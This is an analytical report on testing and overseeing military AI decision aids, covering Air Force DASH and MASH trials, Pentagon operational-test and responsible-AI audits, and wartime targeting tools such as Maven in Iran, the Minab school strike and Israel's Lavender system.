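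The software had the same briefing, and remembering all of it is a real advantage. A headquarters in a major war would also face unfamiliar problems. But the company behind the 97% had first cleaned the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. The "under a minute" excludes that preparation, and someone would have to repeat some of it whenever the data changed.

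The comparison is also between the best tool and typical people. The best human team may have done much better than 48%, and the weakest tool may have done worse. A staff trained in joint operations would be harder for the software to outperform.

Ohlund said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations". Henley defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, but the team must have meant something narrower, such as invented facts, because 3% of even the best tool's plans failed. The War Zone used the word more loosely for DASH-2, where Claude's example was a factor that the software had left out. A tool can therefore avoid hallucinations in Ohlund's sense and still make the subtle errors that Claude described. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

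The 97% is weak evidence that developers had fixed the weather problem, because the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather. Staff introduced some weather effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays, but Henley mentions no case of cloud blocking a weapon's sensor.

### What the Air Force did not publish

The most basic missing number is how many plans the graders scored. If the best tool's 97% meant 32 valid plans out of 33, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 84% to 99.9%. Thousands of plans would narrow the interval, but by less than the same number of independent trials would, because plans for the same problem are not independent. With 300 plans for each of 20 problems and a correlation of 0.1 between plans for the same problem, the survey-statistics correction reduces the 6,000 plans to the equivalent of about 194 independent ones.

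The results for the other tools are missing too. A buyer needs to know whether six tools reached 90% or only one did, because luck or the company's data preparation could explain much of a single success.

The Air Force has also not disclosed who graded the plans, or whether the graders knew which ones came from a machine. Someone who has spent two weeks helping to improve a tool may grade its plans generously, and a sceptical officer may grade them harshly. Blind grading would require typing all the plans into one format, because graders would recognise a list of 300 ranked options as a machine's work. A second grader could then mark the same plans independently, to show how much a "viable" rating depends on the grader.

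Outsiders also cannot tell how hard the problems were, or whether the aided and unaided rounds were equally hard. DASH-2 had a simulated enemy, but none of the published accounts mentions jammed data links, false tracks or attempts to mislead the software. A wrong target position could make a plan useless even if the tool made no mistakes with the data it had.

### MASH and the Space Force

The Air Force next combined the tools in the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) in May 2026. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces and timing. In each simulation, different companies supplied the three tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

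Errors can build up along this chain, so the single-task results from 2025 cannot replace a test of the whole chain. If errors are independent and go uncorrected, three tools that are each right 90% of the time would produce a correct final plan about 73% of the time, or about 91% of the time if each tool is right 97% of the time.

Members of the Space Force, known as Guardians, took part as operators for the first time. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how they looked for limits in the software's reasoning and gave feedback to developers sitting behind them. They brought knowledge of space operations and contested radio environments that most air battle managers lack. Ohlund concluded that the two services need to make the same kind of rapid, coordinated decisions, although they work over different distances and timescales.

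He also pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a general. The time the general takes to decide is added to the time the tools take.

MASH has produced little that outsiders can assess. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six. That is one officer's estimate, and his team had a week of practice as well as a new tool. The laboratory's lead for the trial reported more and better plans in the second week but gave no numbers. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that "data analysis is ongoing" and that initial trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). No figure for the share of plans that were viable has been published.

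Another DASH trial followed in July 2026, with a Guardian in charge of the crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers collected data on the operators' workload, but gives no accuracy figures.

### Learning, certification and trust

The Air Force has answered many of these criticisms by saying that it was not trying to certify anything. Ohlund called DASH-2 part of a "campaign of learning". Claude said that two weeks left no time to build in all the checks and that a tool for real use would take longer. After DASH-3, Ohlund said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use. Commanders of the host squadron want to turn the findings into requirements, so that the Air Force can tell companies what it needs instead of choosing from what they offer.

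Quick, unclassified trials are worth running because they can reveal problems early. Before anyone had bought the software, DASH-2 revealed a missing weather factor and messages that some tools failed to recognise. Companies also found it hard to combine data from different sources, and one team asked the government to release sample data when it invites bids. Developers can act on such findings without knowing a precise error rate.

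But the Air Force has also made larger claims. One colonel said that DASH-2 "proved" human-machine teaming was no longer theoretical, and Henley wrote that MASH had validated the model behind the trials. In September 2026, Edwards reported that Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, the programme's integration lead, had said that capabilities validated in DASH can move securely to classified networks for operational use. A tool moved into use this way will need separate evidence of its error rate, because a trial designed for learning does not establish that rate.

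Officials and people close to the Air Force often describe the remaining problem as one of trust. In July 2026 Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, recommended using simulations with people at the controls to gradually build trust in drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, according to Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). Tucker (2026) adds in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that a technology executive from the weapons company Epirus said at an Air Force conference in September 2026 that trust was crucial when a crew had only seconds to stop a drone. The executive expected people to start inside the loop and eventually move outside it, an outcome in which his company has an interest.

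Greater trust in a tool is useful only if the tool is reliable. Nguyen began DASH-3 as a sceptic and came to trust the software, but the published results do not show whether she and her colleagues also became better at spotting its bad plans. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (War on the Rocks, also September 2026), a more demanding proposal by a test pilot, calls for a manual that gives the risk of each task for an autonomous aircraft as a probability and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare.

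Major General Luke Cropsey, who has overseen the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for keeping AI tasks narrow, so that operators still have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like and can check it. DASH kept each software task narrow, but its problems covered ships, satellites and cyber operations. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that the trial showed him options outside the Air Force, but that he lacked the training to make full use of them. An aid helps him most when it suggests a satellite or destroyer he would not have considered, but he is also less likely to notice if that suggestion is wrong.

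## Operational tests, audits and the rules for fielding

After a planning tool does well in a trial such as DASH, the main formal check before a headquarters uses it is the operational test. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes who is responsible for this test. Contractors and government testers both run developmental tests, but only the government runs operational ones, and it is supposed to do so before full production or deployment. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own organisations for operational testing.

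DOT&E oversees their work. By law, it must approve the operational test plans of every major defense acquisition program, the category that covers the most expensive weapons. The department's own policies add further duties, such as judging whether a test was adequate. The department can change those duties without Congress, unlike the ones set by law. This matters for decision aids because headquarters software may cost far less than a ship or a missile, and so may fall outside the category the law covers.

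The test rules also depend on how the department buys the system. It has separate routes for major weapons, urgent needs, software, and the "middle tier", which covers prototypes and products that it wants within about five years. The same classifier could therefore be subject to different test rules if the department bought it as software rather than as part of a new missile battery.

### Inside an operational test

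Suppose the Army wants to field a new identification aid for air defence crews. Testers first write a plan that names the crews, the targets and the conditions. A unit then receives some of the first systems off the production line. Aircraft and target drones fly towards the unit while instruments record where each one is and what the aid displays. Analysts compare the two records and judge whether the unit could do its job with the system (effectiveness) and whether it could keep the system running in those conditions (suitability).

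Testers need an accurate record of the true positions to tell which icons were wrong. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its fiscal year 2025 report, calls for better tools to collect this "ground truth" on every mission, whatever the range, aircraft or weapon.

Live runs are expensive, so testers try to learn as much as they can from each one. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) again recommends design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for choosing which conditions to combine. Suppose testers have 32 runs to measure the effects of failed IFF, jamming and heavy traffic. They could do eight runs under normal conditions and eight with each problem alone. They would then estimate each effect by comparing eight runs with eight others, and the crew would never face jamming and failed IFF together.

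If they instead run all eight combinations four times each, every comparison is between two sets of 16 runs, and some runs include two or three problems at once. Such combinations are worth testing because Gettysburg's crew had trouble with both IFF and the data link before the shootdown. But even 32 runs without an error would support a claim of only about 91% reliability.

Quade also wants testers to measure a system's usability and the workload, fatigue and frustration it causes. He writes that surveys are often the only way to do this. A survey can show that a crew felt overloaded, but it is a poor way to detect automation bias. Testers need to plant errors to detect that, as in the laboratory experiments.

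### Missing targets, networks and models

A test can be no more realistic than its targets. DOT&E lists dozens of things that US test ranges lack, and several of them limit tests of decision aids:

| What testers need | The gap |
|---|---|
| Aircraft for air defence crews to track and identify | The Army no longer has fighter aircraft of its own to play the enemy and must borrow them from other services |
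| Realistic anti-ship missiles | The Navy's supersonic target drone needs to fly farther and imitate evasive manoeuvres and steep dives |
| A ship to attack at close range | The Navy's unmanned test ship is nearing the end of its service life, and future tests of Aegis upgrades need a replacement |
| Models of enemy radars and missiles | Recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes had only two threat models that US intelligence had validated |
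| A simulation of the whole missile-defence system | Funding for the planned simulation ended in fiscal year 2024 |
| Ships that record missile flight tests | Two are near the end of their lives, and their replacements should be fully ready in fiscal years 2030 and 2031 |

The lack of fighters makes it harder to test for the misidentification problem of 2003. Army testers need fast jets to measure how often a battery mislabels them, preferably on many days and with some of the jets' IFF sets switched off. If the jets are available only during large test events, the crew will see fewer of them, and in less varied conditions.

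Command networks are another weak point. DOT&E wants test ranges to have networks like those used in operations, which connect sensors and weapons across services and classification levels and can use any mix of live, recorded and simulated data. It also wants a joint simulation of Army, Navy, Air Force and Missile Defense Agency air defences. In the shootdowns of 2003 and 2024, other units or people had information that could have corrected the crews' picture of the situation. A test of one battery on one range would not show whether such information reaches the crew in time.

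For systems that recognise ground targets, DOT&E asks for movable replicas of enemy vehicles with the right shape, coatings and radar reflections, and for the camouflage and decoys that real operators would use. A classifier that finds uncovered replicas in an open field may still be poor at finding a launcher under a net. Test ranges also need a larger and more varied set of radio emitters, because a modern battlefield is crowded with signals that most tests leave out.

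DOT&E has an interest in describing these gaps as serious because its chapter supports requests for funding. It does not estimate how much any of them has distorted a test result. But most of the gaps are specific enough for outsiders to check, and their common effect is that a system that passes today has usually faced fewer and simpler threats than it would in a major war.

### Fewer testers and faster schedules

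GAO reports that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to reduce its civilian staff and eliminate functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. Some duplication is wasteful, and developmental and operational testers who share plans and data can find faults earlier and may need a shorter final test. But an independent check always repeats part of someone else's work, so an organisation looking for savings could easily count it as redundant.

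The department began cutting test staff before it knew what expertise it would lose. DOT&E now plans to study the department's remaining test workforce to understand the effect of the cuts, including gaps in emerging technology expertise. It says testing AI-enabled systems requires people who know software integration and data analysis. Such people may be hard to replace, as officials from several services told GAO they struggle to match private-sector pay.

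A second order followed in November 2025 as part of a wider reform of how the department buys weapons. It called for modern test infrastructure and an adaptable approach to testing, but also for less oversight and simpler requirements.

In his March 2026 annual report, Quade writes that testers must take "more extreme measures" to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. DOT&E will try to use data from all three, and from early versions of products that units are already using. It also plans to work with industry to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up sooner, much as the National Academies committee recommended for AI.

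This could help with the shortage of trials. A ship on patrol may process more tracks in a week than a range can provide in a year. But the contractor has a financial interest in the result and can choose easier conditions, and early users may have had an older version of the software. Pooling 200 successful contractor trials with 30 operational ones would give a total of 230, but only the 30 might have involved a tired crew and a broken data link. DOT&E says it will keep using rigorous statistics to combine data from separate events. The analysis will be convincing only if readers can also see the results from each source separately.

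### What the auditors found in the test rules

GAO complains, in part, that the test rules are too slow. For its December 2025 review, it compared them with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, collect users' opinions throughout and use digital twins (virtual copies of a product). The department's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but its policies for major weapons and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. GAO also examined documents from eight weapon programmes and found no evidence that they had used the practices.

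If testers join a program late, the important decisions may already be in the contract. The developmental-test policy does not specify whether testers must have access to the contractor's digital twin. For a machine-learning classifier, a similar omission could leave them without the training data or records of earlier versions, and the department might have to pay extra for both. Officials have drafted a revision that would give the test team a role in writing the requirements, acquisition strategy and contract.

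Late reporting also causes delays. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers traditionally did not share findings until someone had signed the final report. If a developer updates an aid every two weeks and the signature takes two months, the software is four versions newer than the one tested by the time the developer sees the findings.

GAO examined policies because programmes must follow them, whereas guidance is generally optional. The February 2025 guidebook on testing AI is guidance, so a programme manager short of time could probably skip its advice on worst-case errors or held-out data without breaking a rule. DOT&E recognised in its 2023 strategy that testers needed updated guidance for AI-enabled systems.

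The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. GAO had sent the department its draft several months before the November order, so the review does not cover whether the new reforms will fix or worsen these problems.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) adds that federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and recommends that they collect lessons from each purchase and apply them to the next. Military testers have a particular reason to do this because two programmes that buy the same model could share its faults, as other ships shared Gettysburg's IFF fault.

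### Ten AI projects under review

In October 2026 GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the department applies its own principles for AI. It counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026. The auditors assessed selected projects, including automatic target recognition and AI agents, against six tenets of "Responsible AI" from a 2021 memorandum. The tenets cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memorandum is not a formal department instruction, although people who build AI for the Pentagon understood it to be important.

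KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a version of NPR's story, reports the main survey answers from officials on 10 projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the responsible AI tenets. Six had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment, four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after fielding.

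The six who identified risks may well have been more careful than the others, because every serious test plan begins with a list of ways the system could fail. An official who reports no risks may have a safe project or may not have looked for any. NPR's account does not distinguish between these cases.

The four answers about requirements are more worrying. An aid that isn't required to warn its user when its data are out of date can pass verification without doing so. NPR's wording allows for the possibility that these projects had some suitable requirements, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in these four cases no requirements matched the tenets. Some of the projects were at an early stage, when teams can still add requirements fairly cheaply.

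An official who does not know about monitoring may have a colleague who does. But if no one is responsible for monitoring, drift might go unnoticed until there is a bad strike.

GAO selected ten of the 378 projects, less than 3%, and did not choose them at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how common these problems are across the department. Even in a random sample, three answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 7% to 65%. GAO also questioned officials about their projects without testing the software, so the answers may not reflect how well a project works.

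#### Three people in ten posts

The Responsible AI Division, the department's central office for these tenets, had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). That is 126 AI uses per person, compared with 38 if every post were filled. The ratio exaggerates the burden because the services and agencies do most of the work themselves, but they told GAO that better access to expertise would help them.

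In 2022 the department set itself 64 tasks for putting the tenets into practice, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. Its Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from different services discuss common problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap.

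The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. In August 2025 the department placed the office under the official responsible for research and engineering. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation.

The department agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing shortage. GAO told NPR on 22 October that the department had done neither, but GAO had published the report only eight days earlier. Checking in a year whether the council has a charter and the division has more staff will be a better test. GAO has also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, including one to divide responsibilities clearly.

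### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The tenets apply to AI in general, but they come from a memorandum, which has less force than Directive 3000.09. The directive, which the department reissued in 2023, covers only autonomy in weapon systems. It requires realistic tests that include interference by an adversary. This requirement covers software inside a missile battery, because that software is part of a weapon. It may not cover a separate headquarters tool that only ranks targets or suggests plans, because a person chooses the target and another system attacks it.

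That boundary makes sense if the person really decides, but less sense if an officer approves hundreds of suggestions a day and has time to check only a few. The two tools could then cause the same number of wrong strikes, although only one had to be tested against a simulated enemy before fielding. A rule based on the harm a wrong answer could cause and the time available to catch it would cover both.

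The department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritises speed. GAO says it calls for an "AI first" force, sets new timelines and directs officials to measure how AI affects the mission. It also calls for models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Removing a supplier's restrictions lets units use a model for more tasks, which testers would also have to cover, but does not change how often the model errs at a given task.

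Britain has made particular officers responsible for its AI policy. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the UK Ministry of Defence's Responsible AI Senior Officers, covers the ministry's approach and its progress since 2024. Richard and colleagues want someone to be accountable for the uncertainty that remains after testing. A senior officer could fill that role if the post included the power to withdraw a tool from service.

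### How long a test is worth waiting for

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk to the United States than "imperfect alignment". He has a point about delay, because crews waiting for a better aid have to keep using the flawed one they have. If engineers had a correction for Gettysburg's IFF software, every month of testing would leave other ships with the version that mislabeled friendly jets.

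GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for major programmes to deliver a capability at over 12 years. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO compares testing to a canary in a coal mine because it warns of problems that already exist. Eighteen of the 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Skipping testing would have let some of them deliver sooner, but without making the technology any more mature.

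Whether a particular test is worth the wait depends on a few quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an aid has a serious fault, and *q* the chance that the test finds it in time for a repair. A sound aid saves *b* lives a month, and a faulty one costs *h* lives a month until users discover the fault after *D* months. If the test takes *T* months, testing first saves more lives when

*p* × *q* × *h* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *T*

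The left side is the harm the test is expected to prevent, and the right side is the benefit lost while a sound aid waits. In an invented example, an aid has a 20% chance of a fault, and a three-month test finds four in five faults. A sound aid saves two lives a month, and a faulty one causes five deaths a month. The delay then loses 4.8 lives on average. If users would otherwise discover the fault after four months, the test saves 3.2 lives on average, and the army should field the aid at once. If discovery would take eight months, the test saves 6.4 lives and is worth the wait.

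The break-even point in this example is six months, so good monitoring strengthens the case for fielding quickly. Fielding quickly is therefore hard to defend for a project whose own officials do not know whether anyone will monitor it. The formula also treats fielding as all or nothing. A commander could give the aid to one unit while tests continue, which would reduce the harm from both a hidden fault and delay.

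Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September 2026 that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put faster adoption of AI ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees no conflict between the two. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, because testing helps operators learn what a system can and cannot do. The department made a similar argument in 2022, when it presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by overcoming users' hesitation.

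Patriot's history supports them. Commanders lost trust in the system after the second shootdown of 2003, and their restrictions largely took it out of the war.

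## What is known from AI targeting tools used in war

In a war, a tool may be used thousands of times against a real enemy, far more than a test range can stage. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Planners used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, throughout. That many cases would be enough to measure even a small error rate if someone had recorded how often the software was right. The published figures mostly count strikes, users and computing, so they don't measure how well Maven worked.

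### How Maven works

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts find objects in drone video. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, later developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Palantir makes the current version, and more than 100,000 people use it, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

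Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, including radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications. Vision models mark possible targets, and a user can move one into a workflow for commanders to consider. The software then compares the forces available to attack that target and offers options. The user selects an option, can order the strike and watches the result through surveillance feeds, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A language model lets people ask the system questions in plain English.

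In that account, a person approves the strike near the end, after software has influenced which objects appear on the screen and which options accompany them. A planned strike usually also passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. How thoroughly each of them checks the strike matters more than how many people approve it.

Published accuracy figures are old and hard to compare. At the end of 2017, an early Maven algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In later tests, published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone,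 2026) repeats the 60% figure. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and its performance fell elsewhere.

None of these figures is a false-alarm rate, and the software has changed since. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran.

### The campaign against Iran

The 13,000 strikes average about 340 a day, which fits a CSIS estimate, quoted by Newsmax, of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. But retired Admiral Mark Montgomery said in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a book on Project Maven that gives a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day. That is about 15 times the average number of strikes, so it probably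 refers to targets the system could process.

The claimed time savings are also large. Officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The newsletter Tech Brew reports that AI apparently lets about 20 people identify targets on a scale that took 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both claims concern how fast people can produce a list and don't include how long they spent checking it.

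*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, in Breaking Defense, reports that Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words that a language model processes) a day. It is less clear which language model they used. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) quotes a sworn statement from June in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited a version of xAI's Grok. Stanley said Maven had enabled forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

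He was defending xAI's data centre against a lawsuit over its gas turbines, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Both accounts could be true if staff used both models. But nobody can credit or blame a model for a result without knowing which model and version produced the recommendation. Pentagon strategy also requires adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release, so the model could change during a 38-day campaign.

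### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media gave a higher toll. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left planners less time to finalise targets.

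The basic cause is fairly well established. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) describes a preliminary US inquiry that found in March that an American missile had hit the school because of a "targeting error". The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US intelligence still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings.

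The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that *The New York Times* found targeting officials had relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images of that age would be newer than the one showing the football pitch, so the officials' images were probably older than reported or less detailed, unless someone misread them.

Other findings come from anonymous officials. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but no one corrected the database. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike. The officials could not say whether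 such a review would have raised doubts.

The evidence about AI's role is weaker. People involved in the inquiry say that the site was entered into Maven with its old classification and that Maven then listed it among the recommended first-day targets. They also say that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

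No published evidence shows that software mistook the school for a military building or chose on its own to attack it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same distinction. Some members of Congress still do not know whether AI had any role in the targeting. ABNA24, an Iranian news agency, reported in *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI* that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said she had "no reason to believe" that AI was involved but needed to know for certain.

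If the officials are right, the staff may have relied on software for a check it was not doing, a mistake that resembles automation bias. Maven could have met its written specification and still have been unsafe to use this way. Testers could look for this problem with a practice target list that includes sites whose use has changed, counting how many the software flags and how many the staff catch.

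Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. One person familiar with the work says it has caught some anomalies, but does not say how many, or how many false warnings it has given. The function can compare only the records it receives, so it would still miss a remark like the analyst's unless someone linked the two systems.

UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The UN report is not binding (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). The Pentagon's investigators submitted their report in April, and lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the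 Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon would hold its report until after 3 November at the earliest. Outsiders cannot check the anonymous officials' account of Maven's role against the Pentagon report until it is released.

### The September hearing on speed

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" (Lyngaas 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Both statements can be true, because a person can make every decision and still have too little time to notice a mistake.

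The time available to check each target depends on staffing as well as software. Checking 1,000 targets at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. A single civilian-harm specialist working one shift would have 29 seconds per target. Starting the checks weeks before the war would help only with targets already on the list. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that militaries cannot maintain their present form of oversight at machine speed and should agree in advance which judgements stay human.

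### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known error figure for a targeting tool comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A related system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack.

Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that about 90% had been marked correctly. They said that officers then often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

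The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Even if the officers' account is accurate, the 10% is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, not a false-alarm rate. If 30 people in a sample of 300 were wrongly marked, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 14%. If 10% of the whole list were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people.

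The true share could lie outside that interval, because the staff presumably checked names against intelligence the military already had. If those files wrongly listed someone as a militant, the staff would have counted a wrong label as correct. The result also depends on whom the staff counted as a militant.

No comparable error figure has emerged for the Gospel. Tech Brew reports that a former Israeli chief of staff claimed one AI system could generate about 100 targets per day, compared with about 50 per year previously. This figure measures output, which an army could raise by accepting weaker evidence.

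### Why the records give no error rate

Published totals from Iran cover strikes but leave out the recommendations that people rejected. That omission matters because good software with careless reviewers and poor software with careful reviewers can produce the same number of bad strikes:

| Wrong recommendations | Share of those that reviewers catch | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% |
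| 10% | 91% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |

In the table, reviewers are assumed never to reject a good target. An outsider who sees only the strikes cannot tell the cases in the first two rows apart. But if a faster campaign tires the reviewers, the second case can become the third. The first case cannot change in this way because it has no human check.

People also disagree about which strikes were wrong. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House claimed that all the targets in Iran were legitimate, while *The New York Times* and other news organisations showed destroyed civilian facilities. A school can be damaged because someone misidentified it, because a weapon missed, or because blast spread from a real military target. Determining which happened usually requires the strike plan, which the military keeps secret. Mistakes in remote places, or with few witnesses, may never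 become known.

There is also no fair comparison with strikes that people planned without Maven. The opening phase in Iran moved at more than twice the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and the targets were different. A difference in the number of errors might therefore come from the number of strikes, the age of the intelligence, the difficulty of the targets or the quality of the weapons, rather than from Maven.

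### The case for faster targeting

Computers are well suited to some of the work that went wrong at Minab. Software can compare new satellite images with old ones for every site on a target list, while analysts have time to check only some. A system that had linked the analyst's 2019 remark to the targeting database might have saved the school. Livingstone reports that some former officials blame people and outdated data for the strike. On that view, combining data better is part of the remedy.

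People also make such errors when they do not have many AI-assisted strikes to get through. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Supporters say AI can help planners run scenarios to limit casualties and pick suitable weapons. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley praised a tool that US special operations aviators used in the Iran war. Testing his claim that it saved many aircraft would require knowing how many received a warning and what would probably have happened without it.

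Whether Maven reduces mistakes depends heavily on how commanders use the time it saves. If software cuts the preparation of a target list from five hours to five minutes, staff can spend the rest of that time looking for schools, or they can prepare many more targets. According to the officials, staff spent the time before the first day in Iran meeting the demand for a huge opening assault. Maven could still reduce mistakes under a commander who set a lower daily limit on targets.

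### What a usable record would contain

For each recommendation, a headquarters would need to keep five kinds of information:

| Entry | What an assessor could learn |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, software version, and data with their dates | Whether the fault lay in the software or its data |
| The reviewer's decision and reason, including rejections | How many bad recommendations people caught |
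| Time spent on review, and which evidence the reviewer opened | Whether approval involved a real check |
| What the weapon hit, and the harm it did | Whether the strike went as planned |
| A later verdict from someone outside the chain of command | Whether the target was what the planners thought it was |

Part of this record should already exist. The National Archives says that federal agencies should keep records of AI use and results when they rely on them for decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The same article describes a near miss that two lawmakers attribute to AI, in which US forces prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. The record should include such cases too, because a wrong recommendation is still an error by the tool even if someone stops it from being carried out.

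Assessors could estimate the error rate across all 13,000 strikes by investigating a random sample. If they investigated 300 and found nine wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be 1.4% to 5.6%. They would need a second sample, of rejected recommendations, to find out how often the reviewers were right to reject them. The sampling has to be random because strikes that make the news are more likely than others to have gone wrong.

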